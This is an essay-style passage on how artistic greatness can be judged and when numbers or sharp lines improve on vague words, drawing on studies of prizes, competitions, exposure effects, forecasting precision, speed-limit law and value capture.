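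Benton and Gallacher tested this idea more directly in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, published in *Research Matters*. They took 150 GCSE essays that several examiners had already marked. When an examiner had given one essay a higher mark than another, they counted this as choosing the first essay over the second, and they analysed these artificial choices with the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting scores were as good at predicting pupils' marks on other work as scores from real comparisons were.

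This is compatible with the result for paintings, because Zhao and colleagues measured how much experts agreed with one another, while Benton and Gallacher measured how well the scores predicted something else. The examiners also had a detailed marking guide, which may have helped them in some of the ways that comparing helps people without one.

Thurstone's results may not carry over to long works. A person can see two samples of handwriting at a glance, but has to read one essay before the other. By the end of the second, she may be comparing it with a general idea of a good essay, which the method was meant to avoid. The problem would be worse with five-act plays.

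### Ties and pairs that nobody can rank

Many exercises don't let judges call a tie. This does little harm if two essays are equal and the judges choose at random, because each essay will win about half the time and the model will give them equal scores. But the model also gives two works equal scores when half the judges firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other, or when the judges split evenly because the works are on a par or incomparable.

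Asking the same judges again can show whether they have firm but different standards. If many of them change their minds, they may see the works as equal or find them impossible to rank.

A version of the small-improvement argument can separate these last two possibilities. Suppose that judges choose Mozart over Michelangelo half the time when asked who was more creative, and choose the slightly improved Mozart-plus over Mozart 95 per cent of the time. Under the model, Mozart and Michelangelo have equal strength, so Mozart-plus should also beat Michelangelo 95 per cent of the time. If he won only about half the time, no single scale of scores could represent all three comparisons, and the equal scores for Mozart and Michelangelo would be misleading. This wouldn't prove that the two were on a par, since judges may find it easier to notice a small difference between similar things.

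Letting judges call a tie only partly solves the problem. In the study of paintings, one expert never called a tie, while another did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who often calls ties may be right that neither painting is better. Judges also have to decide how close two paintings must be to count as tied, and that boundary is vague too.

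## What lasting reputation shows about artistic greatness

The judges in these experiments compared works over hours or days, whereas readers have been comparing Shakespeare with other writers for four centuries. Orwell came to think that survival was the only test of literary merit. As Ginsburgh (2003) notes in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, time removes some of the errors that fashion, envy and jealousy cause when a work is new. But each generation also learns whom to admire from the previous one, so a lasting reputation could rest on an early mistake that later generations repeated.

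### How well early judgements last

Artists' reputations are fairly stable overall. In 1991 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reported that different measures of dead creators' fame mostly reflect a single underlying ranking. In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray scored people by how much space encyclopedias and histories gave them, with the highest score in each field set at 100. Shakespeare came first among Western writers, followed by Goethe with 81. Michelangelo came first among Western artists, although de Piles had given him only 37 out of 80 points.

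Critics of Murray object that he measured fame, not achievement. Encyclopedia writers read older encyclopedias, so their judgements aren't independent.

Films are easier to study, because people give them prizes when they are new and, decades later, make lists of the best films of all time. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, looked at 66 years of the Oscar for best picture and counted how many of 15 later lists included each film. In 31 of those years, another nominee appeared on more lists than the winner. Fifteen winners appeared on none. *Gigi*, the winner in 1959, is on one list, while *Vertigo*, which wasn't nominated that year, is on all 15.

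In Ginsburgh and Weyers's data, the Academy's winner appeared on more lists than any other nominee in 26 of the 66 years, or 39 per cent. Someone picking one of the five nominees at random would choose such a film at most 20 per cent of the time. This is a fairer comparison than the one Ginsburgh and Weyers use to conclude that the winners were worse on average than the nominees. They compare the winners' average of 3.94 lists per film with 6.28, but the second figure is the average for the best nominee of each year, counting the winner as a nominee, so it can't be lower than the winners' average.

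The voters did much better at choosing the nominees. In 41 of the 66 years, the nominees included the film that later appeared on the most lists. Ginsburgh and Weyers estimate that at least 200 films came out in an average year, and five films picked at random from 200 would include any particular one only 2.5 per cent of the time. So the voters were good at separating the best few films from the rest but not very good at ranking those few. Both figures may overstate how well the voters judged, because a nomination makes a film better known and the people who made the lists knew which films had won.

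Ginsburgh found that, for films made between 1950 and 1980, 26 per cent of Oscar winners appeared on all three of the lists he used, compared with only 6 of 65 Golden Globe winners (about 9 per cent). One of those lists came from a vote by 1,500 people in the American film industry, who may have shared the Academy's tastes.

Ginsburgh also examined the Booker Prize for novels, using the number of editions published 11 to 20 years later as a sign of lasting quality. Only three of the 14 winners from 1969 to 1981 had more editions than every other book on their shortlist, about as many as random choices from the same shortlists would have produced. A count of editions is a rough measure that ignores how many copies each edition sold, so this result doesn't show that the judges chose badly.

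### The order in which pianists play

Prizes also influence later reputation, as the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium shows. Every few years about 85 pianists enter, and 12 reach the final, where two play on each of six evenings. The organisers draw the order of play by lot before the competition begins, so it is unrelated to ability. If the judges responded only to the playing, a pianist's evening shouldn't affect her chances.

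In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) found that it does. The table shows the results for the 132 finalists in the 11 competitions from 1952 to 1991.

| Final rank | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Evening 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 to 12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

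If playing order made no difference, about seven of the 22 pianists who played on each evening should have finished in the top four. Only four from the first evening did, compared with 11 from the fifth. The second pianist each evening also tended to do better than the first. One likely reason is that all the finalists play a concerto the judges have never heard, and the judges may become less severe as they get used to it. They also enter their marks every evening and can't change them later.

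Ginsburgh and Van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this accident to test whether a high rank itself helps a pianist's career. Highly ranked pianists have better careers, but that may be only because they play better. However, if two equally good pianists draw different evenings, the one with the luckier draw may finish higher. If pianists with lucky draws also have better careers on average, their rank must be helping them.

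Ginsburgh and Van Ours found that it does. In Ginsburgh's version of the analysis, 12 critics later rated each pianist from 0 to 4, and finishing one place higher added about 2.4 points to a pianist's total, out of a possible 48. This estimate is imprecise, and it relies partly on the pianists' gender, which could affect a career in other ways. One critic also gave 0 to a pianist she had never heard of, so the total partly measures fame. But even if the estimate is somewhat too high, luck in a draw seems to have affected how critics saw these musicians years later.

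Ginsburgh and Weyers go too far when they say that the finalists seem to be ranked at random. Eight of the pianists who played on the lucky fifth evening still finished in the bottom four. The finalists had already beaten about 70 other pianists, so the differences between them were probably small. A lucky draw could lift one excellent pianist above another, but there is no sign that it could lift a bad pianist above an excellent one.

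### Eight histories for the same songs

We can't rerun history to see whether Shakespeare would become famous again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran a similar experiment with 48 songs by unknown bands. Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them.

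Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, the most popular song was at the top of a list, which made its popularity harder to ignore.

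In both versions, seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second version. If a few early visitors to one world happen to like a song, later visitors are more likely to try it, and some of them download it too, but the same song may never get that start in another world.

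Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among people who couldn't see any counts. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed some of the 12,207 participants an inverted ranking of songs by popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

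These results give some support to Tolstoy's theory that Shakespeare's fame was an "epidemic suggestion". People in a single world would have seen wide agreement about which songs were good, and might not have guessed how much of that agreement came from a few early downloads. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where advertisers and critics also influence people's choices.

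However, the experiment measured what teenagers wanted to download, not artistic merit. Its participants also visited only once, whereas readers can return to a play over a lifetime and change their minds. If plays behave like the songs, luck could easily explain why one good Elizabethan playwright is famous and another forgotten, but it would be much less likely to explain the fame of one of the worst.

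### Whether familiarity makes us like a painting

Lasting fame may also come from the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if we don't remember seeing them. If it applies to art, a famous painting may stay famous because people keep seeing it.

Cutting (2003) studied this using the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' Impressionist pictures and left them to the French state when he died in 1894. Jean-Léon Gérôme, a leading painter of the time, reportedly called such works "filth", and the state eventually took only about half of the collection. Many of the pictures are now among the best-known Impressionist paintings.

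Cutting paired each of 66 pictures from Caillebotte's collection with another by the same artist, similar in style and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 pictures and found 4,232, in 980 books. Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared in more books, but whether they recognised a picture didn't predict their preference.

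This could mean that seeing a picture more often makes people like it, or that publishers choose better pictures. Two other results favour the first explanation. Children, who had probably seen few of the pictures, showed no preference for the ones that appeared more often. Cutting also briefly showed psychology students some of the pictures, the lesser-known ones four times as often as the famous ones. These students chose the lesser-known pictures more often than other students did. The result for children is the weaker evidence, because Hume would say they lacked the practice to see which picture was better.

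Cutting compared similar pictures, often by one of the most admired painters of the period. So his results show that exposure can affect a choice between two Monets, but they don't show that it could make people prefer a beginner's picture to a Monet.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They compared paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", with those of the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. More than 100 students saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they tended to like it.

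By contrast, students liked Millais's paintings more after seeing them repeatedly, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on a picture's quality, perhaps because looking again lets people notice what is good or bad about it. If that is right, and Shakespeare's plays were bad, centuries of exposure should have harmed his reputation.

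In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one bad painter, Kinkade, isn't enough to support a conclusion about bad art. People might tire of Kinkade for a reason unrelated to quality, such as his colours. Cutting says a proper test needs at least two bad painters and two good ones, all from the same period.

Researchers can also guarantee the result by the way they choose the bad painters. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) say they considered the painter Armen Eloyan for a later experiment but dropped him because his pictures grew on them, which they took as a sign that the pictures weren't bad. If researchers remove every supposedly bad painter whose work improves with exposure, only painters whose work doesn't improve will be left.

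The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cutting says he never denied the importance of quality and left it out only because he didn't know how to measure it. He thinks exposure helps keep famous works famous, along with causes such as early purchases by collectors and museum publicity. Nanay argues in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that findings about exposure don't, as they stand, show that there are no facts about aesthetic value. This seems right, because a bias in how people judge something doesn't show there is nothing to judge. But the bias does make a small difference in fame between two good painters weak evidence of which was better.

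### The argument that Shakespeare was born too early

If fame is such an imperfect guide, perhaps we should ignore it and start from population. Sam Bankman-Fried did this in "The Fetishization of the Old", a blog post that Rickard's *Black Swan by Shakespeare* dates to 2012. In the main passage, quoted in *Authors and Greatness* (2023), he wrote that perhaps as few as ten million people could read in Shakespeare's time, compared with over a billion in the West now. He then asked, "What are the odds that the greatest writer would have been born in 1564?"

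He called this a Bayesian argument. In Bayesian reasoning, we start with a prior probability and then revise it in the light of evidence. To work through the argument, suppose there are only two pools of people, an early pool of ten million and a modern pool of a billion, and that Shakespeare was the best writer in the early one. The argument then runs:

1. Every literate person in either pool had the same chance of being the greatest writer.
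2. The early pool contains 10 million of the 1,010 million people.
3. So the prior probability that the greatest writer came from the early pool is about 1 per cent.

Bankman-Fried called such priors "pretty damning", but this is only the first half of a Bayesian calculation. *Authors and Greatness* and UnHerd (2023) both object that he left out the evidence of Shakespeare's reputation. We can add evidence with this formula:

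new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the greatest writer was in the early pool / probability of the evidence if the greatest writer was in the modern pool)

The prior odds are 1 to 100. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, shows how strongly the evidence favours the early pool.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability that the greatest writer was in the early pool |
|---|---|
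| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

Only strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Whether Shakespeare's reputation is strong evidence depends on how likely he would be to have it if somebody in the modern pool were greater. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom *Authors and Greatness* criticises, thinks that people are biased towards old things and that reputations grow with time. Suppose, for illustration, that critics would rank an early writer first 50 per cent of the time if he was the greatest, and 40 per cent if he wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.25, which raises the probability that he was the greatest from about 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

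*Authors and Greatness* answers that Shakespeare has pleased readers from many cultures, who are unlikely to share all the same biases. That would raise the likelihood ratio. But most of those readers had already heard that he was great, which could be a bias they share.

Evidence from the works themselves could be stronger. Suppose that readers compare scenes by Shakespeare with scenes by the best modern playwrights, without knowing who wrote which, and prefer Shakespeare's. If the chance of this result is 60 per cent when he was the greatest writer and 6 per cent when he wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 10. One such result would raise the probability that he was the greatest from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 50 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the experiment would be difficult because Shakespeare's English would reveal his period.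 It also couldn't include great modern writers who are still undiscovered.

The writer Richard Hanania, who defends Bankman-Fried's argument, has proposed an experiment that could count against Shakespeare. A competent writer would study Shakespeare's style and write a sonnet, and intelligent readers who didn't know all of his work would rate it alongside real ones. Hanania predicts that the imitation would do just as well. The experiment would be a useful test of how much Shakespeare's name affects readers, but imitating a style is easier than inventing it. A successful imitation would also be little evidence that its writer could have written *King Lear*.

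### Whether talent and opportunity are spread evenly

The figure of 1 per cent depends on the assumption that every literate person had the same chance of becoming a great playwright. This is doubtful, because people also need a reason to write and somewhere to learn. Shakespeare worked in a city whose theatres paid for new plays in verse, and few people can earn a living that way now. *Thoughts on Shakespeare and Sam Bankman-Fried* adds that talent moves between art forms, as it did from the novel in the nineteenth century to film in the twentieth. If a literate person in the early pool was ten times as likely to become a great playwright, the prior rises from 1 to 9 per cent.

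Hanania mentions that people today have more leisure, score higher on intelligence tests, and can learn from everything written since 1564. If these advantages make a modern person ten times as likely to become a great writer, the prior falls to 0.1 per cent. He also suggests a smaller early pool. If a fifth of England's roughly 3.2 million people in 1560 could read, the pool was 640,000.

We don't know how to balance these considerations, so the prior could reasonably be much higher or lower than 1 per cent. A better test would be whether larger populations have produced more great art in the past. Rushton asks for this kind of evidence in *Population and artistic genius*. He quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who also thinks growing numbers of people have probably taken art to new heights, and asks where today's Beethovens and Wordsworths are.

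His question is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. According to *Thoughts on Shakespeare and Sam Bankman-Fried*, Shakespeare took about a century to become fully canonical. If a writer equal to Shakespeare is alive now, critics may not agree on it until long after today's readers have died.

Hanania's best argument is a comparison with sport. The best performers are nearly always recent in fields where we can measure performance, such as running, weightlifting and memorising the digits of pi. People say that the best lived long ago only in fields where we can't measure it, such as literature and philosophy. He infers that we are biased towards the past whenever nothing corrects us.

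This is a good reason to suspect some bias, but runners all attempt the same task, and each generation can copy the training methods of the one before. Writers get little credit for doing again what Shakespeare did, even if they do it slightly better. So we can't infer from faster running whether plays have improved at a similar rate.

### "Greatest ever" and "great"

Even if the population argument succeeds, it counts only against the claim that Shakespeare was the greatest writer ever. If one literate person in a million becomes a great writer, we should expect about ten great writers in the early pool and about a thousand in the modern one, but the later writers don't make the earlier ones any worse. The chance that the early pool would produce none is only about 1 in 22,000.

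The best early writer might not be far behind the best modern one, even if early writers came from a much smaller pool. If talent follows the same bell curve in both pools, the best of ten million people will typically be about 5.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.0. Making the pool a hundred times as large therefore raises the top by less than one standard deviation, though real talent may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

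The argument also assumes that one writer ranks above all the others. If the best few writers are on a par, or if different reasonable weightings put different writers first, no writer holds that rank and the 1 per cent is not the probability of anything. Bankman-Fried's argument therefore relies on a more complete ranking of writers than many of Shakespeare's admirers need.

Population growth is irrelevant to the comparison between Shakespeare and whoever wrote *King Leir*, because both came from the same early population. Hanania distinguishes between being great by some objective standard, being great compared with one's contemporaries, and inspiring later work. He denies only that Shakespeare was great by an objective standard, and readily accepts that he was great for his time, as Babe Ruth was in baseball.

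## When a number or a sharp line improves on a vague word, and when it does not

Bankman-Fried's argument started from a definite probability, but changing one doubtful assumption could make that probability about ten times larger or smaller. An exact figure can therefore be of little use. Vague words cause problems too, and people who study forecasting and law have identified some of them.

### What "probable" means to different readers

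In March 1951 American intelligence officers reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

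Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of such phrases. They first collected eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt had five steps:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
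| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

No phrase on Kent's scale covers a chance of 15 per cent, but a reader who knew the scale would no longer confuse 20 per cent with 80. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", still disliked it, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent gave up hope of getting the scale printed in every report.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount a more serious misunderstanding. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

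In a survey for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found that people generally agreed about what "probable" meant but often disagreed about other expressions. Even people with the same job can differ widely. For *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer. Those ten may have had a good reason, because a one-in-ten chance of something deadly can seem high enough to call "likely". But a skier who takes the word in its everyday sense will misread the forecast.

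Patients misread leaflets in a similar way. The 2026 review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated the risk at 18 per cent on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated it at 2.1 per cent.

Official definitions help less than we might expect. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent to the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 per cent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 60 to 90 per cent to NATO. Readers also tend not to look up definitions. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind, and measured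 how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If the official range is 5 to 20 per cent and a reader says 1 to 15, the ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent.

The average overlap was 32 per cent for people who saw only the words. A link to a table of definitions raised it to 39 per cent, and about half of the people who had the link never opened it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap much more, to 66 per cent. It's odd that it wasn't even higher, since these readers could see the right answer.

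Literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that different people use it differently. Other studies conflict with the claim that each person is consistent. If that claim is true, most of the confusion comes from people having different standards, and a writer can easily fix it by adding the number she already has in mind.

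### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

However, a forecaster who says 70 per cent may have no reason to prefer that figure to 60 or 80. Aristotle said we should ask for only as much precision as a subject allows, and many analysts think world politics allows very little.

Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if it happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't.

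The researchers then made the forecasts vaguer and scored them again. Analysts who write only "we judge that" something will happen are in effect using two categories, likely and unlikely, so the researchers rounded every forecast to 25 or 75 per cent. They also tried three categories, for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven, for the official scale that US intelligence agencies now use. If precise forecasts were only guesswork, rounding them should not have worsened the scores. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

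| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Official seven-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained people working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 6.1% |

Superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. Part of the reason is that a small rise in a very low score is a large percentage loss. If someone gives a 98 per cent chance to an event that happens, her score is 0.0004, where lower is better. Rounding her forecast to 75 per cent raises the score to 0.0625, which is still quite good but over 150 times as high. Superforecasters' median losses, 142 per cent with two categories and 55 per cent with three, were much smaller than their average losses. But rounding to seven equal categories made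 their forecasts worse in every part of the scale, including the middle, so the loss doesn't come only from near-certainties.

By a cautious statistical test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, roughly the number in the chart Kent had dropped because its distinctions seemed too sharp. Education and skill with numbers were weak predictors of who could be this precise. Practice and an hour's training in probability both helped.

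These results are strong evidence against using phrases like "we judge" and "high confidence". They are much weaker evidence against a scale of seven well-defined words, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 per cent. However, the researchers replaced each word with the middle of its official range, which assumes that every reader knows that range. Most of Wintle and colleagues' readers didn't, so real reports may lose more accuracy than the table shows. The forecasts were also fairly short-term, made on average 76 days before the question closed.

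### Why greatness has no such test

Friedman and colleagues could measure the value of precision because every question in the tournament had an outcome. The organisers had to word each question so that judges could later say what had happened. They could ask "Will North Korea detonate a nuclear bomb before June?" but not "Will North Korea become more dangerous?"

No event will ever settle whether Shakespeare was a greater writer than Marlowe, so if one critic is 90 per cent sure that he was and another is 60 per cent sure, we can't score either of them for accuracy. De Piles's marks out of 20 for painters have the same problem. He gave Raphael 18 for drawing and Rubens 13. We can replace these marks with "superb" and "good", but we can't measure how much accuracy we lose without some independent record of how well the two men drew.

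Researchers could still run the test on related questions. They could ask critics for the probability that each novel on a prize shortlist will be in print in 20 years, then check after 20 years whether rounding the forecasts makes them less accurate. That would show how precisely critics can predict reputation, which is only a rough guide to merit. Or they could ask critics to mark unfamiliar poems out of 100, round one critic's marks to five grades, and check whether the grades predict other critics' opinions as well as the original marks do. If the grades do, the finer marks contained nothing extra that the critics shared. If the original marks predict better, that is evidence only of their reliability.

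### A speed limit or a reasonable speed

Unlike a forecaster, who has to find out how precise she can be, a legislator can just draw a line. Lawyers call "do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" a rule, because it sets a definite line, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules with standards by asking when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials do most of this work in advance when they write a rule. Under a standard, people have to estimate what is acceptable, and a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards tend to cost more to follow and enforce.

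A rule is worth more when the same situation comes up often. Suppose that engineers charge $2,000 to work out a safe speed for a bend, and that without a sign each driver spends a cent's worth of effort working it out. The sign pays for itself after 200,000 drivers. On a farm track it might never do so. Kaplow treats flexibility as a separate matter, though people often say that rules are crude and standards are flexible. A legislature can write a complicated rule, with different speed limits for lorries, rain and darkness.

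Besides cost, vagueness matters because a driver who guesses wrong may be punished. Under a doctrine called "void for vagueness", American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear. They reason that ordinary people must be able to tell what the law forbids, and that the police and juries must not be free to enforce it as they like. The US Supreme Court has called the second reason the more important one.

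Montana once had a law that required people to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions, but it gave no number. The Montana Supreme Court struck it down in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). On a Sunday morning in 1996, a patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new sports car for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable, though he gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The judges asked the state's attorney general how fast someone could drive a new car on a clear day and be sure of staying within the law. He answered that it depended on the place and on the officer's discretion.

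Four of the seven judges struck down the speed requirement. They objected that it listed several factors, including traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead, without indicating how to weigh them. We met the same difficulty in combining a painter's composition, drawing and colour. But a court can't leave a close case unsettled, as critics can when comparing two painters, because it has to convict or acquit.

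The three dissenting judges thought the law was clear enough. One noted that drivers had apparently understood it for 43 years. The other two argued that 85 was plainly too fast for that road, where a tractor might be waiting over the next hill, and that someone whose conduct is clearly illegal can't complain that the law is vague in other cases. A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) dealt with another driver, Leuchtman. The state argued that anyone driving over 100 miles an hour should know it was illegal, but the court didn't consider this because it had already thrown out the whole requirement. The dissenters had a point, because a vague law still has clear cases, and the court gave those up along with the doubtful ones. But a driver who wanted to go as fast as the law allowed still couldn't find out how fast that was.

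The Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, a later version of the law, combines both methods. It sets limits of 25 miles an hour in towns and 70 by day on ordinary highways, and it also requires people to drive more slowly when conditions demand it. Any speed above the limit is too fast, and the vague duty covers ice and fog. Drivers below the limit can still be unsure whether they are going too fast, but the limit narrows the range of doubtful speeds.

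### Whether vagueness itself is useful

Lanius (2021), in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, argues that people who praise vagueness are usually praising something else. A duty to drive reasonably, for example, can make vagueness seem like an advantage because it covers ice, fog and escaped cattle without listing them.

A vague word is often useful because it is general. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Lanius quotes, points out that calling a sweater red saves us the trouble of checking whether it is scarlet. It does so because "red" covers many shades, and a word that covered the same shades with sharp limits would save us the same trouble.

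Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist, imagined an emperor whose diamond has been stolen by one of his 1,000 eunuchs. The only witness says the thief was tall. The emperor can save time by searching the tallest man first and working downwards. Lanius answers that this works because tallness comes in degrees. If "tall" meant "at least 170 cm", the emperor could search in the same order.

In a third example, from the logician Rohit Parikh, Ann asks Bob to fetch a book from the library and tells him only that it is blue. They draw the boundary of "blue" in slightly different places, but Bob will still find the book sooner than if he searched at random. Lanius accepts this, but thinks it shows only that vagueness needn't prevent communication. Bob would do better still if he and Ann drew the boundary in the same place.

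Lanius examines nine arguments for the value of vagueness and finds none conclusive. He thinks a tenth is more promising, but it applies only to the strategic use of vagueness. For example, a reviewer who calls a friend's dull novel "ambitious" may be glad that the word has no precise meaning.

In two large public discussions studied by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents, although politicians sometimes hope that vague wording will help people compromise because each side can read it in its own way. The researchers counted a statement as ambiguous if raters disagreed about how it applied to particular cases, and they used AI language models to simulate the raters. This evidence is preliminary, because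 they had compared the simulated raters with an experiment on real people in only one subject area, and their measure doesn't separate vagueness from other kinds of unclear wording.

Lanius's argument seems right about what makes words like "red" and "tall" useful. But a sharp line takes work to draw, agree on and remember. Ann and Bob could settle the exact limits of "blue" before he leaves for the library, but he would find the book sooner if he just went. Avoiding that work can be a reason to keep using a vague word, even if its vagueness is not itself useful.

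### When a score replaces what it stood for

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a different worry about precision, which he calls value capture. It happens in three steps:

1. Someone cares about something rich and hard to put into words, such as health or learning.
2. She enters a setting that offers a simpler version of it, usually a number, such as a step count or a grade.
3. The simple version takes over her decisions.

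A woman might buy a step counter to improve her health and end up pacing the hall at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, when sleep would do her more good. She has stopped noticing the difference between steps and health, whereas a student who cheats by copying an essay knows that a better grade won't mean he has learned more.

Nguyen thinks institutions like numbers because they make sense to people who know nothing about the details. A record company executive who hasn't heard either of two songs can still see which one people played more often. But a play count is easy to understand only because it leaves so much out. A songwriter who watches it every day may start trying to write popular songs instead of moving ones.

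Value capture also makes it riskier to replace a vague concept with an exact one, as Carnap recommended, because people may lose the ability to check the exact concept against the vague one. If the songwriter now thinks that "a good song" means one with many plays, she can't notice when a wonderful song has few.

The best reply is that judgement without scores can hide bias. American judges have this fear about vague laws. A patrol officer who dislikes drivers from out of state could ticket them for unreasonable speed and let local people pass at the same speed, and the bias would be hard to prove without recorded speeds. Scores can also be biased, but outsiders can analyse them. Economists found that playing order affected the finalists' rankings in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition. This unfairness would have been much harder to detect if the jury had only written a paragraph about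 each pianist.

Nguyen's argument and this reply are compatible, because he objects to people treating a score as their goal, while the reply gives a reason to keep a record of judges' decisions. We can sometimes keep that record without giving people a formula to aim at. For example, when judges compare essays in pairs without a marking guide, researchers can check their choices for bias, but pupils can't raise their scores by ticking off items on a list. Blind judging also reduces some kinds of bias and doesn't require a score.

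### Choosing where to be precise

A number or a sharp line improves on a vague word when it reflects a difference people can detect, or when people need an agreed line and its exact position matters little. The added precision must also affect somebody's decisions enough, or be needed often enough, to justify the work. If a number stands in for a more complex quality, people need to keep checking that it still reflects that quality.

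An arts council that awards grants would have to apply these conditions separately to each part of its work. It should set an exact deadline for applications. The time it chooses is arbitrary, but hundreds of applicants need to know when to stop, and none of them will think that meeting the deadline shows talent. The council could also ask its assessors for the percentage chance that each project will be finished on time. After a few years it could score those forecasts to find out whether its assessors can tell a 70 per cent chance from an 80 per cent chance.

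For artistic merit, the council's panel could instead sort the applications into three or four grades twice, as the critic did with Shakespeare's plays. If only the grades come out the same both times, the panel has no basis for marks out of 100. When the money runs out partway through a grade, drawing lots among the applications in that grade would be fairer than funding the one with 81.4 points and rejecting the one with 81.3.
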